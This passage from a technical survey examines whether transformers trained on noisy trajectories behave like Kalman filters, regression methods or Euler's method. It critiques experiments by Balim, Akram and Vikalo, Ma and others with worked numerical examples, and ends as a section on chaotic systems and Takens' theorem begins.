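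## Comparing predictions with the Kalman filter and simpler estimators

Most researchers who study noisy systems compare a transformer's predictions with those of known algorithms instead of examining its internal computations. They draw many random systems, simulate a noisy trajectory from each, and train the transformer to predict the next observation at every step. They then freeze the weights, draw new systems, and run the transformer and the algorithms on the same trajectories.

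### What the distance from a Kalman filter measures

Such an experiment yields two kinds of number. The mean squared error compares a method's predictions with what happened. The mean squared prediction difference, or MSPD, compares two methods with each other on the same contexts D:

MSPD(A, B) = E[(A(D) − B(D))²].

The true observation does not appear in it.

When one of the two methods is the Kalman filter, however, the MSPD adds nothing to the mean squared error. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, a filter that has the system's matrices makes the best prediction that the data allow, and any predictor's error is the lowest achievable error plus its mean squared distance from the best prediction. For any method T that reads the same data, therefore,

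error(T) = error(Kalman) + MSPD(T, Kalman).

In the opening section's example (F = 0.9, Q = 0.1, H = 1, R = 0.5), the settled filter has a mean squared error of 0.726. A network with an error of 0.746 has an MSPD of exactly 0.02 from the filter, whatever algorithm it uses. Showing that a transformer's predictions are close to the Kalman filter's therefore shows only that they are accurate. Their distance from the predictions of a suboptimal method does give information beyond accuracy.

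### The first match on unseen systems

In *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?* (2023), Balim, Du and colleagues trained a transformer with 12 layers, 8 heads and activations of 256 numbers. They used 50-step sequences from 20,000 linear systems, each with a state of ten numbers and five noisy readings per step. The network received only the readings. On 1,000 new systems, its errors were at first larger than those of a Kalman filter that had the exact matrices, but matched them after about 20 steps. Balim and colleagues attribute the delay to the network needing data to work out the dynamics.

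A regression that predicts each reading from the last ten sets of five has 50 coefficients per reading, but 20 steps contain only about ten complete examples for fitting them. So the network must also have used what it learned in training about the systems in general.

These systems have a lot in common. Balim and colleagues filled F with random numbers between 0 and 1 and rescaled it so that its largest eigenvalue was 0.95. Before rescaling, such a ten-by-ten matrix has one eigenvalue near 5 and nine that are typically below 1 in size. After rescaling, every system has one slow mode that loses 5% per step and nine modes that lose roughly 80% or more. The slow mode also involves all ten state entries in similar proportions. A rule stored in the weights, with small adjustments for each sequence, could therefore predict most of the motion. This makes the match weaker evidence that the network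 identifies systems in context than one would expect from the number of systems.

Balim and colleagues also tried three harder cases, one of which had correlated noise. Each noise value was the sum of five successive random draws, so neighbouring values shared four of their five terms. They gave the Kalman filter only the noise variances, so it was no longer optimal, and the transformer, which had learned the correlation in training, was more accurate. The transformer could still have been filtering, because a Kalman filter whose state included the recent noise draws would be optimal again.

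In the second case, a new random system replaced the old one in the middle of the trajectory. The transformer's error jumped and took about 50 steps to return to its earlier level, compared with 20 steps at the start. Balim and colleagues attribute the slower recovery to the old system's data, which was still in the context. The slow recovery suggests that the network adapts to each system using a long stretch of the context. After those 50 steps, a least-squares fit with equal weights would still take half its data from the old system, so the network may also give old data less weight. However, the systems are so alike that some remaining error could be hard to see.

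*On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* repeated this test in 2026 with more varied matrices, whose entries lay between −1 and 1. Its small transformer adapted after the matrices changed, although it had trained only on trajectories without such a change. A Kalman filter that kept using the old matrices failed to adapt.

The third case was a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Its mass, length and moment of inertia varied between sequences, and the transformer received three noisy mixtures of its six state variables. The transformer was much more accurate than the extended Kalman filter, which approximates the nonlinear equations by linear ones around the current estimate and then applies the usual Kalman filter formulas. Since the extended filter is an approximation, the transformer could be using any of several better methods.

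### Where the match broke down

Balim and colleagues found two kinds of problem on which the transformer did worse. In one, they made F upper-triangular, with diagonal entries between −0.95 and 0.95 and entries above the diagonal between −1 and 1, and the transformer's errors were further from the Kalman filter's. They attribute this to slow mixing, meaning a disturbance affects the readings for a long time. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are its diagonal entries, so none exceeds 0.95 in magnitude, but the entries above the diagonal can make a disturbance grow before it fades. For the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9), a unit disturbance to the state's second entry adds 1 to the first entry after one step and 3.87 after ten, and its effect stays above 1 until the 35th step.

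The triangular systems also differ more from one another, because each has ten independently drawn eigenvalues instead of one shared slow mode. The transformer thus has more to infer from each sequence, which could explain the gap just as well as slow mixing does. Training on slowly mixing triangular systems that all share the same diagonal could separate the two explanations.

The network also did worse when the noise level changed. Balim and colleagues trained it with noise variances of 0.1, and its performance fell when they tested it with other values, especially higher ones. If both variances change by the same factor c, every reading is multiplied by √c, because the trajectories start at zero. The Kalman gain stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio of the variances, and unregularised least squares also scales its predictions correctly. A network that ran either procedure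 exactly would therefore perform as well relative to the filter as it did at the training noise level.

Longer sequences cause a similar failure. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* trained a transformer on 30-step trajectories and tested it on 50-step ones, and its error clearly rose after step 30. A filter applies the same recursion at every step, so it would not have this problem. But the transformer used a GPT-2 architecture, which in its standard form learns a separate embedding for each position, and the later embeddings would have had no training. The failure could come from these embeddings rather than from how the network combines readings.

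Balim and colleagues also prove that the gap between the trained transformer and the best transformer of the same architecture shrinks roughly as 1/√(MT), where M is the number of training systems and T is the number of steps in each trajectory. The theorem does not establish how close the best transformer comes to the Kalman filter.

### Supplying the system in the prompt

Akram and Vikalo, whose final version appeared in 2026, designed their experiments around the construction described earlier, in which a transformer reads the system's matrices from the prompt and runs the filter on them. Their main network had 32 layers, 4 heads and activations of 512 numbers. The system state had eight numbers, each observation was a single number, and the context grew from 10 observations to 40 during training. The prompt contained F and the noise covariances, followed by pairs of a measurement vector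 hₜ and the reading

yₜ = hₜᵀsₜ + noise.

The researchers drew a new random hₜ at every step. They generated F in two ways:

- **Interpolated:** F = (1 − α)I + αU, where U is a random orthogonal matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues are generally complex, so the systems oscillate, and some barely decay.
- **Symmetric:** F = UΣUᵀ, where Σ is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1. The eigenvalues are real, and most systems decay quickly.

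Training on the interpolated systems failed when α was 1 from the start, so the researchers raised its upper limit gradually over 50,000 steps.

Akram and Vikalo compared the transformer with the Kalman filter and with three regression methods: ordinary least squares, ridge regression and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates its estimate after each reading. All three regressions assume that the state never changes, so they fit one vector ŝ to all the pairs (hᵢ, yᵢ) and predict hₜᵀŝ. That assumption holds in the regression problems of earlier studies, but not for a moving state. The researchers chose the SGD step size and the ridge penalty, both 0.01, to bring these methods as close as possible to the transformer. This tuning favours the regressions when their distances from the transformer are compared.

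For the interpolated systems, the transformer's predictions were closest to those of the Kalman filter. For the symmetric systems, they were closest to those of SGD when the context was short and moved towards those of the Kalman filter as the context grew. The gaps between the methods were narrower for the symmetric systems, partly because there is less left to predict as the state decays. With eigenvalues spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 5% of the state's initial squared size remains on average after ten steps, apart from what process noise adds.

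The transformer's resemblance to SGD in short contexts may not come from gradient descent. SGD starts from an estimate of zero. With a step size of 0.01 and one pass through the data, its expected estimate covers only 18% of the distance to a constant state after ten readings, and 55% after 40. Its predictions in short contexts are therefore close to zero. A transformer that predicted small values because of uncertainty would also make predictions close to SGD's, whatever method it used.

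With two readings per step, the network again followed the Kalman filter. It also stayed close when the researchers trained it on Gaussian entries of hₜ and tested it on entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 3, and when they trained it on interpolated systems and tested it on symmetric ones. This suggests that the network uses the matrices in the prompt and does not depend on a narrow family of systems. In Balim and colleagues' main experiment, the network could depend on such a family.

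The agreement extended to forecasts of up to five steps, although the network had trained only on one-step predictions. The researchers fed each prediction back in as though it were a reading. This procedure is exact for a Kalman filter because a reading equal to the prediction leaves the state estimate unchanged.

### Withholding the parameters

Akram and Vikalo then left parts of the system out of the prompt, while the Kalman filter kept all of them.

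| Withheld from the transformer | State size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise covariances | 8 | Little change |
| F and noise covariances | 8 | Closest to SGD |
| F and noise covariances | 2 | Approaches the Kalman filter as the context grows |
| F, noise covariances and measurement vectors | 8 | Error rises sharply |

They suggest that the network infers the missing noise levels, but it may not need to. The noise variances in training all came from the range 0 to 0.025, so the network could have learned typical values, and filters lose little accuracy when these values are wrong. In the one-number example, a filter that assumes R = 0.25 when the true value is 0.5 converges to a gain of 0.427 instead of 0.311, but its mean squared error rises only from 0.726 to 0.737.

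In the eight-dimensional experiment without F, no method could be expected to match a filter that has F, because the readings give too little information about it. F has 64 entries, and the context contains at most 39 earlier readings of one number each. Knowing how the researchers generated F reduces the unknowns to 29 for an interpolated system and 36 for a symmetric one, but the network also has to estimate the eight numbers of the state, and the readings are noisy. Cautious predictions are therefore sensible, and they would again be near those of SGD with a small step size. A two-dimensional F has only four entries, and the transformer could infer enough about it to approach the filter.

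Akram and Vikalo compare the two-dimensional result to the dual Kalman filter, which alternates between two filters. One estimates the state using the current estimate of F, and the other estimates the entries of F, treated as an unchanging state, using the current state estimate. They describe how a transformer could implement this, but they report only that its predictions are close to the ordinary filter's. The dual filter also needs a covariance for the entries of F. This is a 4 × 4 matrix for two-dimensional systems, but for eight-dimensional ones it is 64 × 64 and has 2,080 distinct entries, far more than the 512 numbers in one of the network's activation vectors.

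The task in the last row of the table is impossible if the measurement vectors change at every step, as they do in the main experiments. The next reading is hₜᵀsₜ plus noise, and hₜ is equally likely to point in any direction, so without hₜ the best prediction is zero, even if the network knows the state exactly. The sharp rise in error therefore shows that the measurement vectors are necessary, which follows from the design, but gives no evidence about the network's algorithm.

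### Nonlinear systems, depth and width

For nonlinear systems, Akram and Vikalo compared a 16-layer network with the extended Kalman filter and the particle filter. A particle filter represents the uncertain state with many random guesses, updates each one using the system's dynamics, and gives more weight to those that fit the measurements.

In the simpler system, the state had two numbers and followed

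sₜ₊₁ = F tanh(2sₜ) + noise,

with two linear readings per step. The transformer's error was about the same as those of both filters. The harder task was to track a manoeuvring target with an unknown turn rate from its noisy distance and direction, and here the transformer had the lowest error of all the methods.

That win is partly due to weak baselines. With the correct model and starting distribution, a particle filter approaches the best possible prediction as the number of guesses increases, so a network can beat it only if the filter used too few guesses or the wrong assumptions. The task is also hard for the extended Kalman filter because every target starts almost exactly at the point from which its direction is measured, where a tiny movement can change the direction by any amount. All targets start with nearly the same velocity and turn rate, which a network can learn in training.

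Akram and Vikalo varied the size of the network on the simpler system, with a context of 40. The table gives the MSPD between the transformer and each algorithm, so smaller numbers mean closer agreement.

| Layers | Width | Extended Kalman | Particle filter | SGD, step 0.01 | SGD, step 0.05 | Ridge, penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 1.028 | 0.990 | 0.266 | 1.001 | 0.748 |
| 2 | 512 | 0.245 | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.181 | 0.169 |
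| 4 | 512 | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.360 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| 8 | 512 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.397 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| 16 | 512 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.427 | 0.220 | 0.319 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.068 | 1.041 | 0.283 | 1.036 | 0.795 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.152 | 0.130 | 0.314 | 0.126 | 0.214 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.104 | 0.087 | 0.366 | 0.170 | 0.264 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0.411 | 0.215 | 0.310 |

They conclude that small transformers behave like SGD and ridge regression, and larger ones like the filters. The claim about larger transformers is well supported, because the particle filter is the closest algorithm to full-width transformers with at least four layers and to eight-layer transformers with a width of at least 64.

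The evidence for the first half is weaker. The one-layer network's predictions are close to those of SGD with a step size of 0.01 but very far from those of SGD with a step size of 0.05, and the narrowest network shows the same pattern. If these networks run gradient descent, they must run a slow version. A network that always predicted something near zero would also show this pattern, because its distance from each algorithm would be roughly the average square of that algorithm's predictions, and slow SGD makes the smallest predictions. Adding a baseline that always predicts zero would test this explanation. The two-layer network, which is closest to ridge regression, is a better example of predicting without using the dynamics.

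The largest networks don't replicate the particle filter either. Their MSPD of 0.034 is about three times the variance of the measurement noise, and doubling the depth from 8 to 16 layers did not reduce it. Akram and Vikalo suggest that the architecture's capacity eventually limits agreement more than context length does. The step-by-step construction needs about ten layers per observation, so even the 32-layer network could carry out only about three steps in sequence, for a context of 40 observations.

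### A Kalman filter written as a weighted sum

A network does not need to carry a state estimate from step to step to predict as a Kalman filter does. The opening section showed this for a one-number state, and the same holds in general if F and H stay the same throughout a trajectory. Substituting the settled filter's recursion,

ŝₜ = (F − LH) ŝₜ₋₁ + L yₜ₋₁,

into itself k − 1 times gives

ŝₜ = Σᵢ (F − LH)ⁱ⁻¹ L yₜ₋ᵢ + (F − LH)ᵏ ŝₜ₋ₖ,

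where i runs from 1 to k. The sum involves only past readings, and the predicted reading is Hŝₜ. The last term is all that remains of the recursion. Sattar and colleagues bound its size: with high probability its square is at most a constant times ρ²ᵏ, where ρ is a number below 1 that depends on how quickly the filter forgets. The constant also depends on the variance of the state estimate, which can grow over time if the system itself does not decay, but a slightly longer window makes up for this.

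In the one-number example, the weights start at 0.280 and shrink by a factor of 0.620 with each step back. Cutting the sum off after k readings gives an autoregressive model of order k. The gap between this model's prediction and the filter's is 0.620ᵏ times an earlier estimate, which has variance 0.300.

| Past readings used | MSPD from the Kalman filter | As a share of the filter's own error |
|---|---|---|
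| 1 | 0.115 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.044 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.017 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.003% |

Given enough data, a regression with fitted weights would come at least as close to the Kalman filter as the ten-term sum does. Predictions alone could show whether a transformer uses a recursive filter or the ten-term sum only if its error were within about 0.003% of the filter's. The trained transformers are far less precise than that.

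A weighted sum with weights suited to each system could explain Balim and colleagues' main result, because each test system keeps its matrices for the whole trajectory. The network might find these weights by a regression on stacked observations, like the one von Oswald and colleagues proposed. Balim and colleagues' regression baseline cannot rule out this explanation, because it uses only the previous two steps.

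### Measurement vectors that keep changing

Akram and Vikalo's main design makes the shortcut harder to use because hₜ is new at every step, so the gain never settles and no fixed set of weights works. Suppose h in the one-number system is randomly 1 or −1 at each step. A reading of 0.5 then means the state is near 0.5 if h = 1 and near −0.5 if h = −1, and the sign of the next reading also depends on the next h. Averaged over the signs, successive readings are uncorrelated, so the best fixed weights are all zero.

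The Kalman prediction is still a weighted sum of past readings, but the weight on each reading now depends on F, the noise levels, and the measurement vectors for that reading and all later ones. A network that agrees with the filter must therefore combine each reading with its measurement vector and account for how the state has moved since. The experiments with fixed matrices do not support a conclusion this strong.

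It still does not require a recursion. Without process noise, each reading is a noisy linear function of the initial state,

yᵢ = hᵢᵀFⁱs₀ + noise,

so one ridge regression over the whole context can estimate s₀, and multiplying by a power of F carries the estimate to the present. With F = 0.9, h = 1, R = 0.5, no process noise, a prior variance of 1 and readings of 1 and 0.5, this regression predicts a third reading of 0.484. The Kalman filter, working one reading at a time, also predicts 0.484. The two agree exactly for any number of readings when the ridge penalty matches the prior. With process noise, the regression has to allow for the disturbances that accumulate between the readings, but it remains a single calculation over all of them.

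Akram and Vikalo's comparison separates methods that account for the dynamics from methods that treat the state as constant. However, a network that ran a regression using F would beat all three of their regression baselines and match the Kalman filter, so the comparison can't show whether a network does this or keeps a running estimate.

### Asking the network for the state

Akram and Vikalo also trained a separate network to output the state, with the true states as targets. It read one number per step from interpolated systems, and its prompt included F, the noise covariances and the measurement vectors. As the context grew, its error approached that of the Kalman filter, and its estimates moved away from those of the three regressions. A transformer can therefore learn to estimate a hidden state when trained on true states, but this result does not carry over directly to the networks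 trained only on readings.

The transformers' outputs can still be used to recover a state estimate, because the Kalman prediction hₜᵀŝₜ⁻ is linear in the last measurement vector, hₜ. An experimenter could keep the rest of the context the same and run the network eight times, each time with a last vector that picks out one entry of the state. The eight predictions would together be an estimate of the state. A network that matches the filter for every hₜ would reproduce the filter's estimate this way, but it could compute each prediction separately from the past readings and never assemble the state in its activations.

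Finding the Kalman estimate in a transformer's activations would not show that the transformer runs the Kalman filter either. Sattar and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network that has no recursion, yet its middle layer matched the Kalman estimates closely after a linear change of coordinates. Averaged over the state's coordinates, it accounted for 99.9% of the variance in the estimates for a random four-dimensional system, 99.5% for an underwater vehicle model and 97.9% for an aircraft model. The lowest figure for a single coordinate was 82%, in the aircraft model.

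Overwriting the network's estimate at one position could show whether it uses a recursive filter or a regression over the whole context. In a recursive filter, each estimate starts from the previous one, so the change should affect later predictions, by an amount that shrinks as new readings arrive. In a regression, each prediction is computed directly from the readings, so the change should have no effect on later predictions. Akram and Vikalo leave the study of the network's internal representations to future work.

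## Comparing predictions with Euler's method on differential equations

Euler's method is a much weaker baseline than the Kalman filter, which no method can beat on the problems it was designed for. A transformer can match or beat Euler's method without doing anything similar, so evidence that it takes Euler-like steps has to come from the pattern of its errors or from its activations.

### What Euler steps would look like

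Euler's method has a single-step error proportional to Δt². For the spring with ω = 1, one step from (1, 0) misses the true state by 0.124 when Δt = 0.5 and by 0.031 when Δt = 0.25. Over a fixed stretch of time, these errors add up to a total error proportional to Δt. *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020) uses this scaling as a test. On a log-log plot of total error against Δt, an integrator of order r follows a line of slope r, so Euler's method, which has order one, follows a line of slope one.

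An experimenter could apply the test to transformers trained on many different time steps, such as Kantamneni and colleagues' spring models, by plotting the one-step error against Δt on log-log axes. A slope of 2 would fit Euler's method, but it would also fit any other method whose one-step error is proportional to Δt², such as the rule 2sₜ − sₜ₋₁, which repeats the latest change.

The line is also visible only where the integrator's error is larger than the other sources of error. *The Discovery of Dynamics via Linear Multistep Methods and Deep Learning* (2021) divides a learned model's error into parts due to the time step, the network's limited capacity and imperfect training. Below some step size, the last two dominate and the curve flattens. For transformers, this may happen while the step size is still fairly large. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with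 Sequence Models*, their mean squared error on differential equations stayed near 0.0001, a typical error of 0.01, whether they had 4 layers or 24. One Euler step on the example spring has a position error below 0.01 when Δt is below 0.14.

A network can even take Euler steps without making Euler's errors. Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, trained small networks (not transformers) on the spring's states at intervals of 0.1. The network supplied a rate of change, and a built-in Euler step turned it into the next state. Training compared only the resulting states with the data, so it rewarded whatever rate made the Euler step come out right. For this spring, that rate is the state multiplied by

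(F − I)/Δt, with rows (−0.050, 0.998) and (−0.998, −0.050),

where F is the one-step map. The true matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The table shows the amplitude at time 10 that Euler's method gives with each matrix. It should be 1.

| Step used for prediction | Euler with the true matrix | Euler with the learned matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.67 | 1.64 |
| 0.1 (the training step) | 1.64 | 1.00 |
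| 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | 1.005 | 0.61 |

Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that the network's error was very low at the training step size and rose sharply at smaller and larger steps, while the ordinary Euler method kept improving as the step shrank. They found the same pattern on four other systems, including a pendulum and a predator–prey model. When they built in a fourth-order Runge–Kutta step, which evaluates the rate of change four times, the error fell steadily as the step shrank and then levelled off.

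Duthé and colleagues suggest that a transformer could learn an altered differential equation whose numerical solution passes exactly through the sampled data. Numerical analysts call this the inverse modified differential equation. Duthé and colleagues offer the idea as motivation and do not test it.

At a single time step, this possibility is not distinct from using the one-step map, because

F s = s + Δt · [(F − I)/Δt] s.

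The left side multiplies the state by a matrix, and the right side takes an Euler step with an altered rate of change. A transformer's residual connection also adds a change to its input, so the form of the calculation isn't evidence for Euler's method either. The claim that a transformer uses Euler steps is meaningful only if it means that the added change is Δt times the true rate, As.

One way to check is to replace the integrator. *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* kept the learned rate of change and used it in a higher-order method. Predictions became much more accurate at larger steps if the rate had been learned with the second-order midpoint method, and much less accurate if it had been learned with Euler's method. Those networks had a separate component for the rate. To run this check on a transformer, researchers would first have to find the rate in its activations.

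For a spring, a probe for the rate of change would have to test for the acceleration, −ω²x, to show that the model had inferred anything, because the other component, the velocity, is already in the input. The time step would also have to be long enough to distinguish the true rate from the average rate over the step. For the state (1, 0) with ω = 1 and Δt = 0.5, the true rate is (0, −1) and the average rate is (−0.245, −0.959).

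### GPT-2 models and solved equations

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trajectories*, compared transformers with Euler's method directly. They used the architecture of the language model GPT-2, with 12 or 24 layers and activations of 256 numbers, and trained it for 600,000 steps on equations of the form

dy/dt + (α₁t + α₂) y = β₁ exp(β₂t), starting from y(0) = y₀.

The prompt is a list of solved problems, not the past of a trajectory. Each problem pairs an input with its solution. The input consists of five numbers (α₁, α₂, β₁, β₂ and y₀), a final time and a number of time points, and the solution is given at those points. The list ends with a new input, and the model returns the whole solution at once. During training, the researchers gradually lengthened the list to 41 entries. They counted errors only at the requested time points because they had padded shorter solutions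 with zeros.

This task differs from predicting an unfamiliar system from its past because the input gives the full equation. In the data Ma and colleagues describe, each problem has its own coefficients, but the same function maps coefficients to solutions in every prompt, so training could store that function in the weights. Further examples might still help, for instance by letting the model interpolate between similar problems, but they contain no information about the new equation that isn't already in its input.

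The models did become more accurate with more examples. In a preliminary experiment on the simpler equation dy/dt = ay + b, the mean squared error fell along a line of slope −0.92 on a log-log plot against the number of examples. A straight line on such a plot is a power law, not exponential convergence as Ma and colleagues call it. Doubling the number of examples cuts the squared error by about 47%, whatever the starting number. Under exponential convergence, each doubling would cut the error by a larger proportion than the last.

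The slope of −0.92 is for squared error, so the model's typical error falls only in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power −0.46. Euler's method would have a slope of −1 on a plot of unsquared error against the number of steps, so the similarity between the two slopes is a coincidence.

In their main comparison, Ma and colleagues gave Euler's method as many steps as the transformer had examples. They tested both the explicit method described above and the implicit method, which uses the rate of change at the end of the step instead of the beginning. The transformers were more accurate than both methods on some problems and about as accurate on others. Doubling the depth from 12 to 24 layers helped only slightly, and the classical methods were still better on problems that required high precision.

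Matching the number of steps to the number of examples makes the result hard to interpret, because there is no natural way to decide how many steps one example is worth. For dy/dt = −y, solved from y₀ = 0.6 to time 1, explicit Euler has an error of 0.0028 with 40 steps, 0.0014 with 80 and 0.00028 with 400. Implicit Euler's errors are almost the same size but in the opposite direction. Both methods have order one, although the paper's summary table gives the implicit method order two. A network could therefore be more accurate than Euler's method with 40 steps but less accurate than the same method with 400.

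Ma and colleagues compare only accuracy. They do not probe or alter the activations, and they plot error against the number of examples or Euler steps, not the step size of any method the network might be using. Some of their results are still evidence against the transformer taking plain Euler steps. When every coefficient is zero, the solution stays at its starting value, 0.6 in their example, and Euler's method is exactly right because it adds zero at each step, but the transformer made its usual error. This evidence is weak, since a network could be running Euler's method imprecisely.

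A plot from the preliminary experiment is more informative. The equation is dy/dt = 1.7y + 1, starting from 0.1, and the solution reaches 16.8 at time 1.9. The model has 12 layers and produces the whole curve in one pass, so if each layer took one Euler step, the curve would end at 11.4. But Ma and colleagues report near-perfect agreement with the true solution. The model might still take 12 steps with altered rates of change, as in the table above, but then it would not be making Euler's approximation.

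Ma and colleagues also tested coefficients outside the training range, widening the range of α₁ from ±1 to ±2 and α₂ from ±2 to ±3. The predictions stayed reasonably accurate and still improved with more examples. They conclude that the transformers have regions of stable error at least as large as those of Euler's method. But they draw the boundaries of these regions at 50% and 70% of each method's own range of errors. A method with one very large error in a corner of the map would therefore seem to have a large stable region, so the maps do not show which method is more accurate.

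Their maps of how fast the error falls come closer to testing the method. Euler's rate of improvement was steady across the coefficients, whereas the transformers' rate fluctuated and had sudden dips. A network that ran Euler's method on the given equation should have the same steady rate, although the network's rate is again measured against the number of examples.

The sign of the errors would be a simpler test. When a solution curves upward, as both dy/dt = −y and dy/dt = 1.7y + 1 do from these starting points, explicit Euler always underestimates it and implicit Euler always overestimates it. A transformer whose errors had neither bias would probably not be using either method.

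### Estimating the parameters, then solving

A network can also predict a trajectory without stepping through it. Ahmed and Yang study equations whose form is the same throughout training but whose parameters and starting state vary. Their construction, outlined earlier, uses noisy states at irregular times to predict the state at a query time τ:

- A feed-forward network computes the state that each of a fixed set of candidate parameter values would produce at each observation's time. Attention averages the squared errors over the observations, and the network keeps the candidate with the lowest average.
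- Gradient descent refines that candidate. At each step, every token computes the correction that its own observation implies, and attention averages the corrections.
- A further network, trained or built to approximate the equation's solution, takes the refined parameters and τ and returns the state.

The first stage needs a search because the squared error can have several local minima, and gradient descent from a bad starting point can converge to the wrong one. The search also takes the most computation, because covering the parameter space requires many more candidates as the number of parameters grows.

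The guarantee separates the sources of error. Leaving out constants, the error of the prediction is at most

ε_sol + S (√(log n / n) + ε_grad + ε_gd).

Here n is the number of observations, ε_grad is the error in the network's gradients, and ε_gd is the error from stopping gradient descent after a finite number of steps. Having finite observations, ε_grad and ε_gd all cause errors in the parameters, which S, the largest sensitivity of the solution to its parameters, converts into errors in the state. ε_sol is the error of the approximate solution. Only the term with n shrinks as the context grows. A second theorem adds a term for imperfect training and an error from training on a finite number of systems M, which contributes roughly P/M to the squared error for a network with P weights.

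This bound contains no time step, but ε_sol could still include error from Euler's method. Ahmed and Yang show that the solution network can consist of K Euler steps of size τ/K, in which case its depth grows in proportion to K and its error shrinks as 1/K. A transformer could therefore both estimate the parameters and use Euler's method. For short query times, the error of such a network would grow roughly as τ², regardless of how far apart the observations were. For example, ten Euler steps on dy/dt = −y from y = 1 give an error of 0.00046 at τ = 0.1 and 0.0017 at τ = 0.2.

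A network that learns the one-step map does not need equations of a fixed form, because it can fit the map to whatever transitions it is given. However, it needs evenly spaced observations and can predict distant times only by repeating its step, so its errors can accumulate. The parametric network predicts the state at any τ in one evaluation and works with irregular times, but only for equations like those in training.

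Ahmed and Yang trained 16-layer transformers with 64-dimensional activations on up to 524,288 systems from each of four families. In the forced linear family, dx/dt = −x + ω₁ + ω₂t, the solution is linear in the unknowns, so they can be fitted by ordinary regression. The other families were logistic growth, a birth–death equation and the Stuart–Landau oscillator, a nonlinear system that settles into a steady cycle. Errors generally fell with more observations and more training systems, then levelled off. Networks trained on the forced linear family with 128 observations per system kept improving when given more than 128 at test time.

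The network's error was fairly low even with only two observations of a forced linear system. Two observations cannot determine the system's three unknowns, so the network must have relied on the range of parameters it had seen in training. In a separate test, a network trained on eight observations closely matched the posterior mean, the best possible estimate given the training distribution, for contexts of about 8 to 16. As with the Kalman filter, this match shows only that the network was accurate. With longer contexts the network fell behind the classical estimators, which would not happen if it ran one of them exactly.

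Accurate prediction of the birth–death equation, dx/dt = (b − d)x − cx², does not require knowing b and d individually, because they affect the trajectory only through their difference. Rates of b = 1.2 and d = 0.4 produce the same trajectory as b = 1.0 and d = 0.2, so no amount of data could distinguish them, yet the transformer predicted these trajectories accurately. A probe for b alone could therefore fail on a network that estimates b − d perfectly.

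The experiment closest to a test of the two-part method compared a transformer that predicted the state directly with one that estimated the parameters, which the researchers then put into the exact solution. The direct predictions were generally slightly worse. The bound suggests this result, since the direct network also has to approximate the solution, but almost any imperfect predictor would be slightly worse than one with the exact solution built in. Ahmed and Yang say the comparison does not show whether the direct network works in two parts.

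### What matching or beating Euler implies

A transformer that is clearly more accurate than Euler's method at a given step size is not taking plain Euler steps of that size. It could be taking smaller steps, using a higher-order method, multiplying the state by a fitted one-step map, estimating the equation's parameters and evaluating its solution, or interpolating between solutions stored during training. If the two are equally accurate, we can rule out even fewer methods.

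Some differential equations do not require time stepping at all. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, each prompt contains 25 solved examples of

u′(t) = α₁c(t) + α₂u(t) + α₃

with the same unknown α's but different starting values and forcing functions c. At a fixed query time, the solution is a constant plus a weighted sum of the starting value and the forcing values. Regression on the examples can estimate the weights without computing a single rate of change.

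The same experiment gives an example of stronger evidence from predictions. The experimenters trained a network that used convolutions instead of attention to output the gradient for this regression, then applied it repeatedly. Its mean squared error was about 10⁻¹⁰, and it tracked ordinary gradient descent almost exactly even when the equations, forcing functions and starting values came from outside the training range. The comparison of GPT-2 models with Euler's method does not show such close agreement in cases where the two would be expected to fail differently.

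No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have looked for an estimate of the derivative inside a transformer trained to predict trajectories, or tested whether the transformer's errors scale with step size according to an integrator's order. The closest results are from the probes described earlier, which looked for AΔt in Kantamneni and colleagues' spring models and for A in ODEFormer.

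## Chaotic systems: the transition probabilities a model implies

A chaotic system magnifies small errors exponentially, so even an accurate integrator that starts from a slightly wrong state soon diverges from the true trajectory. A forecaster can still estimate how likely the system is to be in each part of its range a few steps later, for example by counting how often the system has moved from one part to another. Bao, Lai and Gilpin argue in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (February 2026, revised in April) that a small transformer forecasts unfamiliar systems in roughly this way.

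Their transformer has two layers with one attention head each. They train it on one coordinate of a single system, freeze the weights, and have it forecast a different system. They repeat this for many pairs of systems. Its training did not reward adapting to a new system, unlike that of most models described so far, which learned from thousands of systems.

### Recovering the state from one coordinate

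One coordinate of a system usually does not determine what comes next. The Hénon map is a standard chaotic system with a state of two numbers, and its first coordinate obeys

xₜ₊₁ = 1 − 1.4xₜ² + 0.3xₜ₋₁.

If the present value is 0.5, the next value is 0.83 when the previous value was 0.6, and 0.47 when it was −0.6. The present value alone is therefore not enough to predict the next one, but the present and previous values together are.

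Takens' theorem, published in 1981, applies to a system without noise that settles on a smooth set of dimension d and is measured through one smooth function of its state. For all but exceptional choices of that function, 2d + 1 successive readings are enough to determine the state. Each stack of 2d + 1 readings therefore determines the next stack, so the stacks follow the original dynamics in different coordinates.

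The number 2d + 1 comes from geometry. Two different states can't be told apart if they produce the same stack of readings, and the set then crosses itself when drawn in the space of stacks. A closed loop (d = 1) often crosses itself in a plane, but in three dimensions (2d + 1) a small nudge removes any crossing.

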